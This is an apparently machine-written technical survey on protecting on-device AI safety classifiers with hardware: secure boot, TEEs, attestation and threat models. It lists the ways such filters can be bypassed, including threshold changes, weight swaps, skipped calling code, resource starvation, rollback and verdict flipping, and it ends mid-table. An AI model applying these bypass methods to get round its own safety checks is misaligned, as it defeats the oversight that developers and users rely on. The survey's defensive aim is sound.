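# Hardware protection for AI safety filters on phones and laptops

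## What is a safety classifier on a phone or laptop, and what does it depend on?

Generative models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, used to run almost entirely in data centres. Smaller ones now run on phones and laptops, where they summarise messages, answer questions and edit photographs without a network connection. Developers often pair such a model, the generator, with a safety classifier (also called a filter, guard model or guardrail). The classifier consists of a model that scores a prompt or an output for safety, a threshold that turns the score into a decision to allow or block it, and the code that acts on that decision.

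A company that runs a safety filter on a server also controls the server, but a phone is in the user's hands, and anyone with enough access to it can alter, replace or skip the filter. Hardware protection means using features of the chip to prevent this, such as start-up code that checks signatures, registers that software cannot rewrite once they are locked, and memory that the main operating system cannot access. These features are meant to protect integrity, which means that nobody has changed the code, weights, settings or verdicts without authorisation.

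Research on protecting models on phones has mostly focused on confidentiality, which means that nobody can read the weights without authorisation, rather than on integrity. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, sorts the defences into obfuscating the model, authorising its use, running it in isolated hardware and watermarking it. Most of these defences are meant to stop a rival from copying the model. A filter can stay secret and still never run, so results about confidentiality need checking before anyone applies them to integrity.

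### The path of one prompt

Suppose a user with no internet connection types a question into an assistant app. The app passes the text to a system interface, a set of functions that the operating system or a bundled library provides for running models. An input classifier checks the prompt first. If it allows the prompt, the generator writes an answer, an output classifier checks the prompt and answer together, and the app displays the answer. If either classifier flags the text, the surrounding code shows a stock refusal instead.

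Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, write the second half of this path as a formula. Call the prompt x, the generator's answer y, the fixed refusal y₀ and the classifier's label s, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The response r that reaches the user then follows

p(r | x, y) = p(s=1 | x, y) · 1[r = y] + p(s=0 | x, y) · 1[r = y₀]

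where 1[…] equals one if the statement in the brackets holds and zero otherwise. In words: a safe label releases the answer, and an unsafe label swaps in the refusal. The generator has no part in that choice. By the time the output classifier runs, the forbidden answer already sits complete in the device's memory, and the only thing between it and the screen is a branch in some ordinary code.

Chat apps usually show words as the generator produces them. If the classifier's verdict arrives after the last word, the user has already read the text, as *PGuard* (2026) points out. The app can hold back the whole answer, which makes the user wait, or run the classifier repeatedly as the answer grows, which takes more computation. *PGuard* instead reads the generator's internal signals, and its simpler form adds less than 1.3% to the delay. That measurement comes from a generator with 122 billion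 parameters (learned numbers), which is far too big for a phone.

### The parts of a filter

The weights are the numbers that the classifier learned in training. If someone replaces the weights file with another in the same format, the classifier still runs normally but allows whatever the new weights allow. Many classifiers give a score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks everything that scores above a set number, the threshold. Changing the threshold to 1 stops the filter from blocking anything, even if every other file is intact.

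Smaller changes to the threshold matter too. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) set the thresholds of two classifiers so that each would wrongly flag only 1% of harmless texts. At that setting, one caught 44.8% of the harmful texts and the other 10.1%. Allowing more false alarms would let the same weights catch more harmful texts but also block more harmless ones, so whoever controls the threshold controls that balance.

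A tokenizer cuts text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number from a fixed list before the classifier reads it. Image filters have an equivalent step that rescales the picture and normalises its pixel values. If the token list is changed, the classifier receives gibberish and its verdict is worthless. A classifier's output can also depend on a list. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) trimmed their classifier's output from about 128,000 possible tokens to 20, including "safe" and "unsafe". A later step maps those 20 back onto the full vocabulary, and an error in that mapping could reverse every verdict.

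The classifier also depends on the inference engine, the program that does its arithmetic on the main processor, the graphics processor or the NPU (neural processing unit, a block of the chip that speeds up neural-network arithmetic). An altered engine can return the same harmless score for every input. The calling code determines whether the classifier runs at all. For *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) built an Android chat app with a prompt filter in front of the generator, and they made the filter switchable so they could compare answers with and without it. In such an app, changing a single setting turns off the filter. The last dependency is the code that acts on the verdict, which is the branch in the formula above. If that code ignores the label, the user sees y every time.

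So a defence that covers only the weights leaves five other parts open, and an attacker can defeat the classifier through any one of them. The parts also vary greatly in size, from hundreds of megabytes for the weights to perhaps four bytes for the threshold.

### Why the filter runs locally, and what that costs

Huang and colleagues give privacy, shorter delays and offline use as the reasons for running models on the device. For a filter, privacy and offline use are close to decisive. A remote filter would have to receive every prompt, which would undo the privacy of running the generator locally. Without a connection, the device could only block everything or let everything through.

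The privacy case for running the classifier on the device is even stronger for agents, which are programs that operate a phone by tapping through its apps. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a classifier that judges an agent's next action rather than chat text, and notes that a cloud version would receive every screen, including payments, messages and medical records.

Speed is a weaker argument than it looks. On a phone chip, the Snapdragon 8 Elite, the larger of their two classifiers took a median of 4.70 seconds per action. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached over the network from the same device, took 5.11 seconds. It also blocked 95.5% of the violations, where the local model in that configuration blocked 71.4%. (Gemini was the teacher from which the small model learned, so some gap is no surprise.)

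Without a server, the provider also can't directly observe how the filter is working. A server operator can log blocked prompts, notice a new trick spreading across many accounts, and change the filter's threshold or weights for everyone the same day. With filters that run on phones, the provider has no central record unless the phones send reports, which brings back the privacy problem. Corrections arrive as updates, which the owner may postpone or never install.

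The developer's bigger loss is control over the machine that runs the filter. A user of a cloud service can only send text to the filter. On a phone, the filter is a set of files, and Huang and colleagues note that shipping them there moves them outside the boundary the developer controls. If someone modifies or replaces the model file, the phone runs the new version.

### How large a filter is, and how well small ones work

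Fedorov and colleagues at Meta built a safety classifier that runs on a phone. They began with a language model that takes up about 2.8 GB on a device. They removed four of its 16 layers, narrowed part of each remaining layer by about a fifth, stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and cut the output layer as described above. The result takes up 440 MB. On a Motorola Razr, using only the main processor, it wrote at least 30 tokens per second after an initial wait of at most 2.5 seconds. That wait is most of the delay, because a verdict is only a few tokens long.

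Compression did little harm to the model's performance in English. On Meta's internal test, the small model scored an F1 of 0.904, compared with 0.899 before compression. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that were harmful and the share of harmful texts that were flagged.) In French, however, the compressed model flagged 7.2% of harmless texts, up from 1.2% before compression.

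Later classifiers vary in size. Na's LeanGuard processes at most a few hundred words in a single pass and has about a third as many parameters as Meta's model. It still matched classifiers with 1 and 3 billion parameters that generate written reasoning before giving a verdict. Nakka and colleagues' prompt filter had an average delay, across three phones of different ages, that a user would hardly notice.

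| Classifier | Parameters | Size | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 (2024) | 1.1 billion | 440 MB file | up to 2.5 s to the first token, phone processor |
| LiteLMGuard (2025) | not stated | not stated | about 135 ms per prompt, average of three phones |
| LeanGuard (2026) | 395 million | roughly 200 MB if stored at 4 bits per weight (arithmetic) | no phone timing |
| MobileGrail, smaller version (2026) | 1.6 billion | 1.10 GiB of memory in use | 5.64 s per action, Snapdragon 8 Elite |
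| MobileGrail, larger version (2026) | 2 billion | 3.67 GiB of memory in use | 4.70 s per action, Snapdragon 8 Elite |

These figures are large compared with those of a generator small enough to run on a phone. Alfarra and colleagues paired a generator of about 1 billion parameters with a Llama Guard model of similar size. Computation per token rose from 2.1 to 4.6 billion operations, and memory use doubled. The share of safe responses to a set of harmful prompts rose from 71% to 99%, but a larger Llama Guard model scored the responses, and it may miss some of the same harmful content as the smaller one.

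To avoid the memory and computation that a separate classifier needs, researchers trained its behaviour into a short prefix that the device puts before every prompt. The prefix adds under 1% to the memory and under 10% to the computation, and it recovers part of the classifier's safety gain. The prefix itself then needs protecting, because removing it restores the original generator and there is no separate verdict to check or enforce.

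Some classifiers need much less computation. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared neural models on data-centre graphics chips with classifiers that weigh the frequency of words and character sequences, and so can run on an ordinary processor. They used nine public collections of jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its restrictions. When the training and test data came from the same mix, the best word-and-character classifier reached an F1 of 0.968 and the best neural one 0.974. The fastest classifier took 3.4 milliseconds per prompt, but this was measured on a 32-core server and shouldn't be taken as the time on a phone.

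Then they trained on four of the collections and tested on the other five. Every lightweight classifier scored an F1 below 0.43. F1 is a poor measure here because 97% of the test set is malicious, so a filter that blocked everything would score 0.985. But the catch rate was also low, and the best lightweight classifier caught only 27% of the attacks. Another problem is that 72% of the attacks were confidently labeled benign, so a design that sends only uncertain prompts to a larger model would never have sent those.

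Larger models also did worse on unfamiliar data. The one built on Google's Gemma-2B, which had scored highest on familiar data, dropped to 0.795. On deliberately misspelled prompts it scored 0.687, while the best of the classifiers that need little compute scored 0.948. A neural model of only 130 million parameters did well in all three tests, but it had been trained on a broader range of data and needed 1.7 seconds per prompt without a graphics chip.

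Much of this drop seems to come from testing on unfamiliar data. When Majhi and colleagues trained the Gemma classifier on a mix of all nine collections, its score on the same five-collection test rose to 0.997. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, saw a similar drop in a 322-million-parameter classifier on a data-centre chip. It judged 98.85% of cases correctly on legal and compliance questions like those it had trained on, and 56.81% on a general safety benchmark.

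The hardware has to accept the developer's updates to the classifier and refuse everyone else's. Storing the classifier in memory that nobody can ever write to would be the simplest way to prevent changes, but within months the filter would face prompts unlike anything in its training. Protecting a classifier from tampering also doesn't improve it, so a filter that misses most new attacks will keep missing them.

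### Privilege levels and root access

Whether someone can change a part of the filter depends on how much privilege their software has. Processors enforce several privilege levels, and software at one level can usually inspect and alter less privileged software.

Apps have the least privilege. Each runs in its own region of memory, and on phones the operating system also keeps it out of other apps' files. The kernel, the core of the operating system, allocates memory, opens files and controls devices such as the NPU, so it can ordinarily read and rewrite any app's memory. A hypervisor, on devices that have one, has more privilege than the kernel. Hypervisors were originally built to run several operating systems on one machine, but they can also deny the kernel access to chosen regions of memory. The most privileged part of the firmware, the code the manufacturer installs to start and manage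 the chip, has more privilege than any of these.

Many devices also have a separate security processor with its own memory and a small amount of software. The main processor can send it requests but cannot read its memory. A security processor is one way to build a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the system whose memory and execution the hardware isolates from the main operating system. Other TEEs run on the main processor and rely on it to enforce that isolation.

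"Root" is the administrator account on Unix-like systems, including Android. A person with root access can read every app's files, replace many system files and, on many devices, load code into the kernel. Phone makers ship phones without root access, and people gain it by unlocking the start-up software or exploiting a flaw. On iPhones this is usually called "jailbreaking", which is unrelated to jailbreak prompts. Laptop owners normally have administrator rights from the first day. Root access alone does not give control of the hypervisor, the firmware or the security processor, so defences against root tend to place their checks there.

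A filter inside an ordinary app is among the least protected. Other apps cannot access its weights, threshold or calling code, but anything running as root or in the kernel can read and change all three.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single bit in a 440 MB weights file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A device can therefore check the whole file by computing its hash and comparing it with the 32 bytes expected. The check is reliable only if the expected value is stored securely, because someone who can rewrite both the file and the expected value can pass it.

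Digital signatures let the developer update the filter as often as needed. The developer generates a key pair, keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into every device. For each release, the developer signs the filter's hash with the private key, and the device verifies the signature with the public key. Only the holder of the private key can sign, though anyone can verify. The device has to protect only one short public key, or its hash.

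A signature covers only what the developer hashed, so if the weights file is signed but the settings file is not, someone can still change the filter's threshold without invalidating the signature. An old release with a known weakness also still has a valid signature.

Encryption instead keeps data confidential by scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. Basic encryption does not reveal tampering unless the designer adds a keyed checksum. Anyone can download Llama Guard's weights, so encrypting them on a phone would hide nothing from an attacker, but their integrity still matters.

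Checking a hash or signature also verifies the file only at that moment. Once the device has copied the weights into working memory, software with kernel privilege can alter the copy without changing the file. The program that does the check is itself a file on the same device, so something has to check it before it runs.

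## Who would tamper with the classifier, and what must a defence guarantee?

How much of that checking must happen in hardware depends on the attacker. A signature check inside the app stops someone who swaps a file on a download server, but not someone who can edit the app. Security engineers record their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model, which lists what the attacker can reach, what they want and which attacks the design does not cover. Huang and colleagues list practical threat models for generative AI on phones as work still to be done, so a threat model for a safety filter has to borrow from neighbouring fields.

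### The attackers, by position

The weakest attacker controls only the inputs. This attacker may be a user who types a jailbreak prompt, or a stranger who hides instructions in a web page that an assistant will read. The attack doesn't change any of the developer's files, so hardware protection has nothing to detect, and the outcome depends on how good the classifier is.

A malicious app cannot access the filter's files or memory, but it can send prompts to any model that the operating system offers to all apps, and it can use up memory that the filter needs. Malware with kernel access has escaped the limits on apps, usually through a flaw in the system, and can rewrite the filter itself. The device's owner is a victim of this malware and would remove it if they noticed it.

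An owner with root access has much the same technical power as that malware, plus some practical advantages. The owner can restart the phone at will, keep it offline, decline updates, restore an old backup and spend months on one attempt without having to hide. If the attempt works, the owner can publish it as a tool for people with no skill.

An owner with laboratory equipment can open the case and work on the chips directly, for instance by reading the signals between processor and memory. Designers often exclude this attacker. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a language model inside a phone's TEE. It excludes physical attacks on memory because the TEE it uses, Arm's TrustZone, does not encrypt memory.

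The last attacker, an insider with the signing keys, needs no access to the phone. If this person signs a weakened filter, every device accepts it as genuine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) warned of a similar attacker, a maintainer who leaves a "trap door" in an operating system. Anderson's remedy was a personnel measure rather than a hardware one: vetting everyone who designs or maintains the software.

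Huang and colleagues sort attackers into three levels. Input-level adversaries control only the data. Model-level adversaries can copy or change the stored model. Execution-level adversaries can observe or interfere with the running process. A malicious app starts at the input level and moves up only if it breaks out of its confinement. Kernel malware and the root owner work at both the model and execution levels, and laboratory equipment gives an execution-level adversary better tools. The scheme omits the insider, because all three levels cover attacks that begin after the developer has shipped the model.

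The same survey rates input-level attacks as less practical, since users normally decide what goes into a model on their own phone. Model-level attacks are often more practical, because anyone can install an app on a phone they control and take it apart. Execution-level attacks are practical on the attacker's own device, but much harder against another person's running phone or against isolated hardware.

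The judgement about inputs doesn't apply to a safety filter because it depends on the user being the victim. A person who wants a forbidden answer types the input themselves, which makes this the easiest attack. The judgement about the attacker's own phone applies fully, since that is the phone on which the filter is supposed to work.

### When the owner is the adversary

Most device security protects owners who want it. Screen locks and encrypted storage keep out thieves and strangers, and an owner who turns them off mainly harms themselves. When a developer imposes a filter, however, the defence may have to keep out the device's own user.

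The reversal has precedents. Anderson's "malicious user" had a legitimate account on a shared military computer but lacked clearance for some of the secrets on it. However, the Air Force owned that computer and could guard its room. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) comes closer, describing trusted hardware as a device designed to keep computations confidential and intact even if its owner may be compromised. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025), assurance is for the "model owner", who paid to train the model and has to ship it to other people's devices.

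The closest published work on protecting a filter itself concerns a server. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who runs an AI agent for the public and claims to screen its answers, but who may skip the filter or run a weakened one. They use remote attestation, in which a machine sends a distant party a signed report of the software it has measured.

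The operator runs a public program f, which contains the filter, inside a TEE. As f loads, the TEE records its hash, the measurement m. For each input x and response r, the program computes

d = Hash(x, r)

and the TEE signs m and d together. The user works out the expected m from the public source code, compares d with the conversation and verifies the signature. Jin and colleagues tried changing the filter's code, the signed report and the response, and verification caught all 210 attempts. The filter and the agent took 25% to 38% longer than they did outside the TEE.

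Jin and colleagues' scheme relies on a user who wants the proof and can distrust an answer that comes without one. A phone owner who has removed the filter has no reason to ask for a proof. The check would have to come from either the developer's server, which an offline phone can't reach, or a component on the phone that withholds any answer that lacks one.

Many owners do want the filter, though. A parent may want it on a child's phone, and a person whose assistant can send money may want it to catch instructions planted in an email. If the adversary is malware, the defence can rely on the owner to act on a warning. It can include an off switch, as long as software alone can't operate it. It also doesn't need to resist laboratory attacks, because malware can't open the device's case.

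None of this works against a hostile owner, who will ignore the warning, press the switch and, if it's worth the trouble, open the case. The parent's situation falls in between, because the owner supports the filter but the child who holds the phone all day may not.

### From the aims of attack to the guarantees

Someone attacking a filter may try to alter it, replace it, skip it, starve it of resources, read it or roll it back to an older version. Each aim implies a guarantee that the defence must provide.

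Integrity protection guards against an attacker altering or replacing the filter. It has to cover every part of the filter and its verdicts, not only the weights. Huang and colleagues add that protection has to cover a model in every form it takes on the device, from the stored file to the copy in memory.

Freshness checks protect against rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an old filter. The old filter still carries a valid signature, so the device must also refuse any version older than a set minimum. An offline phone can't learn that a newer version exists, so these checks can prevent a return to an older version but can't ensure that the filter is current. Verdicts need freshness too, because an attacker could save the "safe" verdict for a harmless answer and present it again with a harmful one, without altering the filter. Jin and colleagues' hash d prevents this by tying each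 report to one input and one response.

To prevent an attacker from skipping the classifier, a defence must ensure that every prompt and every output passes through it, whichever app made the request. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the general principle complete mediation, meaning that every access to every object must be checked.

In a starvation attack, the attacker deprives the filter of memory or processor time until it crashes or answers too late. The defence is to fail closed, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which recommends basing decisions on permission rather than exclusion. The difference can be one line of code. Code that blocks an answer only when the verdict is "unsafe" lets everything through once the verdicts stop, so a system that fails closed requires a "safe" verdict before it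 releases an answer. The drawback is that an honest owner's assistant also stops working whenever the phone runs short of memory.

The case for keeping the weights secret is weaker. Someone who can read them can use them to search for inputs that the classifier misjudges. The systematic review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 244 real-world mobile models in which attackers with access to the internals succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attackers without it. But it also reports an attack on an Android malware detector that had a 99.12% success rate without access to the model's internals, after an average of 77 queries. A phone's owner can query a local filter any number of times without being detected by a server.

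Jin and colleagues go further and require the filter to be public, because users couldn't otherwise work out its expected measurement. They accept that a dishonest operator can then practise against it. Confidentiality may slow an attacker, but the filter can be defeated if any of the other four guarantees is lost.

The table applies this to a filter running in an ordinary app without hardware protection. Each cell shows whether the attacker can break the guarantee.

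| Attacker | Integrity | Freshness | Mediation | Failing closed | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls inputs only | No | No | No | Perhaps, with inputs that overload the classifier | No, but can probe with queries |
| Malicious app | No | No | For its own requests, if each app does its own filtering | Perhaps, by using up memory | No |
| Malware with kernel access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
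| Owner with root access | Yes | Yes, also by refusing updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner with laboratory equipment | Yes, perhaps even with hardware checks in place | Yes, likewise | Yes, likewise | Yes, likewise | Yes, likewise |
| Insider with signing keys | Yes, with a valid signature | Yes, by signing old code as new | Yes, by signing code that omits the check | Yes, by signing code that fails open | Only with access to the files or their keys |

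Hardware protection can help most against kernel malware and a device owner with root access, whose power comes from software privilege. It does little against crafted inputs, and it can't be used to distinguish a malicious insider's signature from a legitimate one.

### The reference-monitor conditions

Anderson's report combined several of these demands in the idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

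An attacker who can alter the check can make it approve anything. Programs that run without the check become part of the security mechanism, so they must meet the same conditions as the check. Nobody has grounds for certifying the system as secure unless someone can establish that the check works in every case.

Anderson applied the conditions to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own region of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the system did not always invoke it. The operating system as a whole did not qualify as the monitor either. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify, and testers had broken into it several times, so it was not tamper-proof.

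A filter in an ordinary app offers about as little protection. The app's calling code determines whether the classifier runs, as Nakka and colleagues' switchable filter showed. Any other program that can load the generator's weights can run the generator without the filter. Other apps cannot tamper with the filter, but the kernel and the root account can.

The size condition is the hardest to meet. An engineer could completely verify the branch that acts on the verdict, which takes up a few lines. But a classifier may have a billion parameters, and no known analysis can show that it judges every text correctly. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were harmless. The classifier also needs software to run on. Wang and colleagues estimate that the standard driver for one mobile NPU, together with the parts of Linux it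 relies on, exceeds 60,000 lines.

One way out is to separate the filter into a classifier, which serves as the policy, and the code that enforces it. The enforcing code checks the classifier's hash, calls the classifier, waits for the verdict and withholds the answer if necessary. This code could be small enough to satisfy Anderson. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) supports this division, noting that the reference-monitor concept leaves the choice of policy open. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on guardrails for AI agents, takes a similar approach. It describes two kinds of guarantee, one that holds relative to a fixed source of judgements and one that sets a statistical limit on risk. Neither means that the agent is safe in general. Hardware could therefore ensure that a particular, unaltered classifier judged every answer, but not that it judged correctly.

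The monitor must also be separate from the model it controls. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares AI agents with operating systems, argues that a rule in the prompt can't serve as a monitor because the model receives it in the same input as untrusted text, which can override it. A separate classifier is better placed, but *Ring-0 by Default* adds that a model used as a monitor still reads text that the agent it controls can write.

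*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a reference monitor built for AI agents on servers. For each prompt, the system lists the tools and system calls that the task requires. A monitor inside a TEE compares every action with the list before the agent carries it out, and blocks anything that doesn't match. The attestations added less than 1% to the running time. A list is easy to check, but it can't settle some questions, such as whether sending a patient's data to a given recipient breaks privacy law. For those, the system uses a language model as judge, which again raises the difficulty of verifying a model.

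They don't trust the server's operating system, but they exclude attacks that need physical access. Anderson had to make the same assumption, because the reference monitor depends on guarded premises, protected communication lines and hardware that works properly. A phone in its owner's hands isn't on guarded premises, so the chip itself has to resist whatever physical attacks the defence is meant to cover.

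### What researchers have defended so far

Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025 on models that run on phones and other small devices. These are apparently ten earlier surveys and 61 technical papers, of which 17 present attacks and 44 defences. The review sorts the technical papers by the kind of attack they carry out or try to stop.

| Class of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
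|---|---|---|
| Model theft | 4 | 27 |
| Adversarial inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Data privacy | 2 | 10 |
| Integrity | 2 | 3 |
| Physical | 2 | 3 |
| Availability | 1 | 0 |

Model theft accounts for 24% of the attack papers and 61% of the defence papers, although the defence column adds up to 43, one short of the review's total, and the review's abstract gives the share for theft as half. The review lists no defence papers for adversarial inputs, which an attacker crafts so that the model misjudges them, or for availability attacks, which exhaust the device's resources. A safety filter faces both, because an attacker can write jailbreak prompts or starve the filter of resources.

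Part of the imbalance may come from how the reviewers searched. Their query for defences included "obfuscation", "model protection" and "privacy-preserving", but not "integrity", "attestation" or "secure boot". Some of the designs also address tampering as well as theft. Even so, three integrity defences are very few, and two of them protect models small enough for microcontrollers. Such defences would need to stop attacks like the two integrity attacks in the review. One compromised the models in 54 of 116 Android apps, and the other corrupted the preparation of inputs in 81.56% of 320 apps.

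Huang and colleagues' catalogue of defences similarly lists every TEE design as a remedy for model theft only. The only defence it lists against altered weights is MMGuard, which verifies a model's hash when the app starts and added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up. This check runs in the app's own code, which the device's owner can rewrite.

### Where a threat model for theft stops fitting

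Much of the work on preventing model theft also applies to protecting a classifier. Wang and colleagues defend against a curious user or malicious app that has compromised the phone's main operating system, and a filter has to withstand the same attacker. Their trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold, excludes that operating system. It consists of the TEE's own small operating system, its NPU driver, the program that runs the model, and the underlying hardware and firmware. They rely on secure boot to keep these parts intact. They also protect the NPU's jobs from tampering, because a corrupted job could leak the weights.

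But Wang and colleagues exclude denial of service because it doesn't compromise confidentiality. That is reasonable for theft, since a thief gains nothing from a model that won't run, but disabling a safety filter may let every answer through.

Defences that hold back part of a model run into the same problem. NNSplitter, one of the systems in Huang and colleagues' survey, keeps 0.002% of a model's weights in trusted hardware. Without them, the model's accuracy falls to 10%, so a stolen copy is nearly worthless. But an attacker who wants to get past a classifier would benefit from that drop in accuracy. Other designs disguise the weights and send much of the arithmetic to a faster processor outside the TEE. This can keep the weights secret, but unless the TEE verifies the results that come back, software outside it can change the numbers that determine the verdict.

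In other respects, theft is harder to defend against. A thief who reads the weights once, on any phone, can keep them permanently, so a defence against theft must account for even faint leaks, such as patterns in power consumption. Those leaks matter little for a filter whose weights are already public. Bypassing a filter on one phone doesn't affect others unless the attacker shares the method.

A defence against tampering must also protect more of the system than a defence against theft. To prevent theft, it is enough to protect the classifier inside the TEE, because the one-word verdict that leaves it reveals almost nothing about the weights. To prevent tampering, the verdict must also be protected until the answer is shown or withheld. If the code that does this runs in an ordinary app, an owner with root access can change "unsafe" to "safe" after the verdict leaves the TEE, however well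 the TEE protected the classifier.

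## How does secure boot check the classifier before it runs?

An owner with root access can rewrite any check that runs in ordinary software, so the checking has to start from code that the owner can't rewrite. Secure boot does this with a start-up sequence in which each stage verifies the signature of the next before running it. The sequence begins at the root of trust, the hardware and fixed code that nothing else on the device checks. If the maker extends the sequence to the classifier's files, the device will not load a classifier that lacks an authorised signature.

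### From the chip to the classifier's files

When someone turns on a phone, the processor first runs a short program called the boot ROM, which the factory builds into the chip. Nobody, including the manufacturer, can change it later, so a mistake in the boot ROM lasts as long as the chip.

The boot ROM needs the maker's public key to verify the next stage. Some makers write the key into the boot ROM. Others burn it into fuses, which are bits that the factory can set once and nobody can reset. To save space, they may burn only the key's hash. The default signing key in the Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* is a 4,096-bit RSA key, which would take more than 4,000 fuses, while its SHA-256 hash takes 256. When the fuses hold only the hash, the full key comes with the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The boot ROM hashes that key, compares the result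 with the fuses, and uses the key only if they match.

The bootloader sets up memory and storage and verifies the kernel. The next part to verify is the system partition, which holds the operating system's own files. Hashing all of its gigabytes at every start would take too long, so the device verifies one signed hash that represents the whole partition, and the kernel checks each piece against it when reading that piece. If the maker puts the classifier on this partition, the same hash covers the weights, the threshold, the token list and the calling code. A filter inside an app that the owner downloaded is stored elsewhere, so these checks don't cover it.

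Secure boot also needs little computing power. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise an earlier survey of models on microcontrollers, which found that secure boot is practical on those chips, although they lack the computing power for defences such as obfuscation.

### Where the makers' chains differ

An iPhone's boot ROM contains Apple's public key and uses it to verify the bootloader, iBoot, which then verifies and starts the kernel, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*. If a bootloader fails to load or verify, the phone stops booting and enters a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings. Apple's security processor, the Secure Enclave, verifies its own software in a similar way.

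Since iOS 15, the bootloader has also checked a hash of the system volume's entire contents, which Apple calls a "seal". Apple's *Signed system volume security* describes the seal as covering every byte, data as well as code. This matters for a classifier because Apple's separate code-signing check applies to executable files, which don't include a classifier's weights or threshold. Apple doesn't let iPhone users turn the seal off.

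A Mac with Apple's own chips starts in much the same way as an iPhone, but the owner can choose between three security levels. Under Full Security, the Mac behaves like an iPhone. Reduced Security also accepts older versions of macOS and lets the owner add other companies' kernel extensions. Permissive Security accepts a kernel that the owner built. To lower the level, the owner holds down the power button to enter a recovery system and then logs in, which malware can't do by itself. The Secure Enclave signs the owner's choice with a key that exists only in that Mac. The owner can also turn off the seal on the system volume, but only after turning off FileVault, which encrypts the disk.

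Most Android phone manufacturers burn a key into the device and use it to verify the first bootloader, which verifies the later ones and eventually the kernel, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Implement dm-verity*. A signed table called vbmeta lists the expected hashes for the partitions that hold the kernel, the system, and the manufacturer's own software.

Under the lock states defined in the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, a failed check stops an Android phone only if its bootloader is locked. An unlocked phone shows a warning and starts even if its system isn't properly signed. On models whose maker allows unlocking, the owner runs a command from a computer and confirms it on the phone. The phone then erases all personal data so that a thief can't read it by unlocking a stolen phone, but this does little to deter an owner who has a backup.

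Google's Pixel phones also let the owner install their own public key and lock the phone again. The phone then starts systems that carry either the owner's signature or the maker's, so a locked bootloader doesn't prove that the maker's filter is present. The bootloader passes the operating system a color code, described in the Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow*: green for a locked phone without an owner's key, yellow for a locked phone that uses one, and orange for an unlocked phone. But an owner-built operating system can ignore the code.

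According to Microsoft, the firmware on a Windows laptop checks the signature on each piece of boot software, including the operating system, using keys that the PC maker stores in the firmware. The Windows bootloader then verifies the kernel, and the kernel verifies the boot drivers and start-up files, according to a Microsoft article quoted in CIAOPS's *All the Guards*. This chain doesn't cover a classifier's weights, because they play no part in starting Windows, unless a developer adds a check to software that it does cover. Secure Boot is on by default in Windows 11 devices, according to Microsoft's *What is Secure Boot?* (2023). On most laptops, the owner can turn it off in the firmware settings.

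| Device | Key behind the first check | What the chain covers | How the owner can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Apple's, in the boot ROM | Bootloader, kernel, every byte of the system volume | No supported way |
| Mac with Apple's chips | Apple's, in the boot ROM | The same, unless the owner turns off the seal | Choose a lower security level in the recovery system |
| Android phone | The manufacturer's, usually burned into the device | Bootloaders, kernel, system and vendor partitions | Unlock the bootloader, if the maker allows it, and lose the data on the phone |
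| Windows laptop | The PC maker's choice of keys, in the firmware | Firmware drivers, bootloader, kernel, boot drivers, start-up files | Turn off Secure Boot in the firmware menu, on most models |

The iPhone's secure boot chain therefore protects a filter on the system partition from an owner without a working exploit. The other three chains protect it from malware and from owners who don't change the settings.

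### Refusing to run, or recording and continuing

These chains use verified boot, in which a device refuses to run code with the wrong signature. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next, records the hash in a protected register and runs the next stage whatever the hash is. Many PCs do both. Microsoft says Windows devices record a hash of each piece of early boot software in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component with its own registers.

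A TPM has only a few registers for many components, so each register has to combine several measurements. Software can't write a chosen value into the register. It can only extend the value that is already there:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || joins two strings end to end. The register resets to a fixed value, here zero, only when the device restarts.

Suppose a device takes a measurement k of its kernel and then a measurement c of its classifier. The register ends at H(H(0 || k) || c). A toy hash function shows what happens if someone interferes. Let every value have two digits, and let H take the joined four-digit number, divide it by 97 and keep the remainder. Let k be 23 and c be 58.

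| What the device measured | Steps | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, then classifier | 0023 gives 23; 2358 gives 30 | 30 |
| Kernel only | 0023 gives 23 | 23 |
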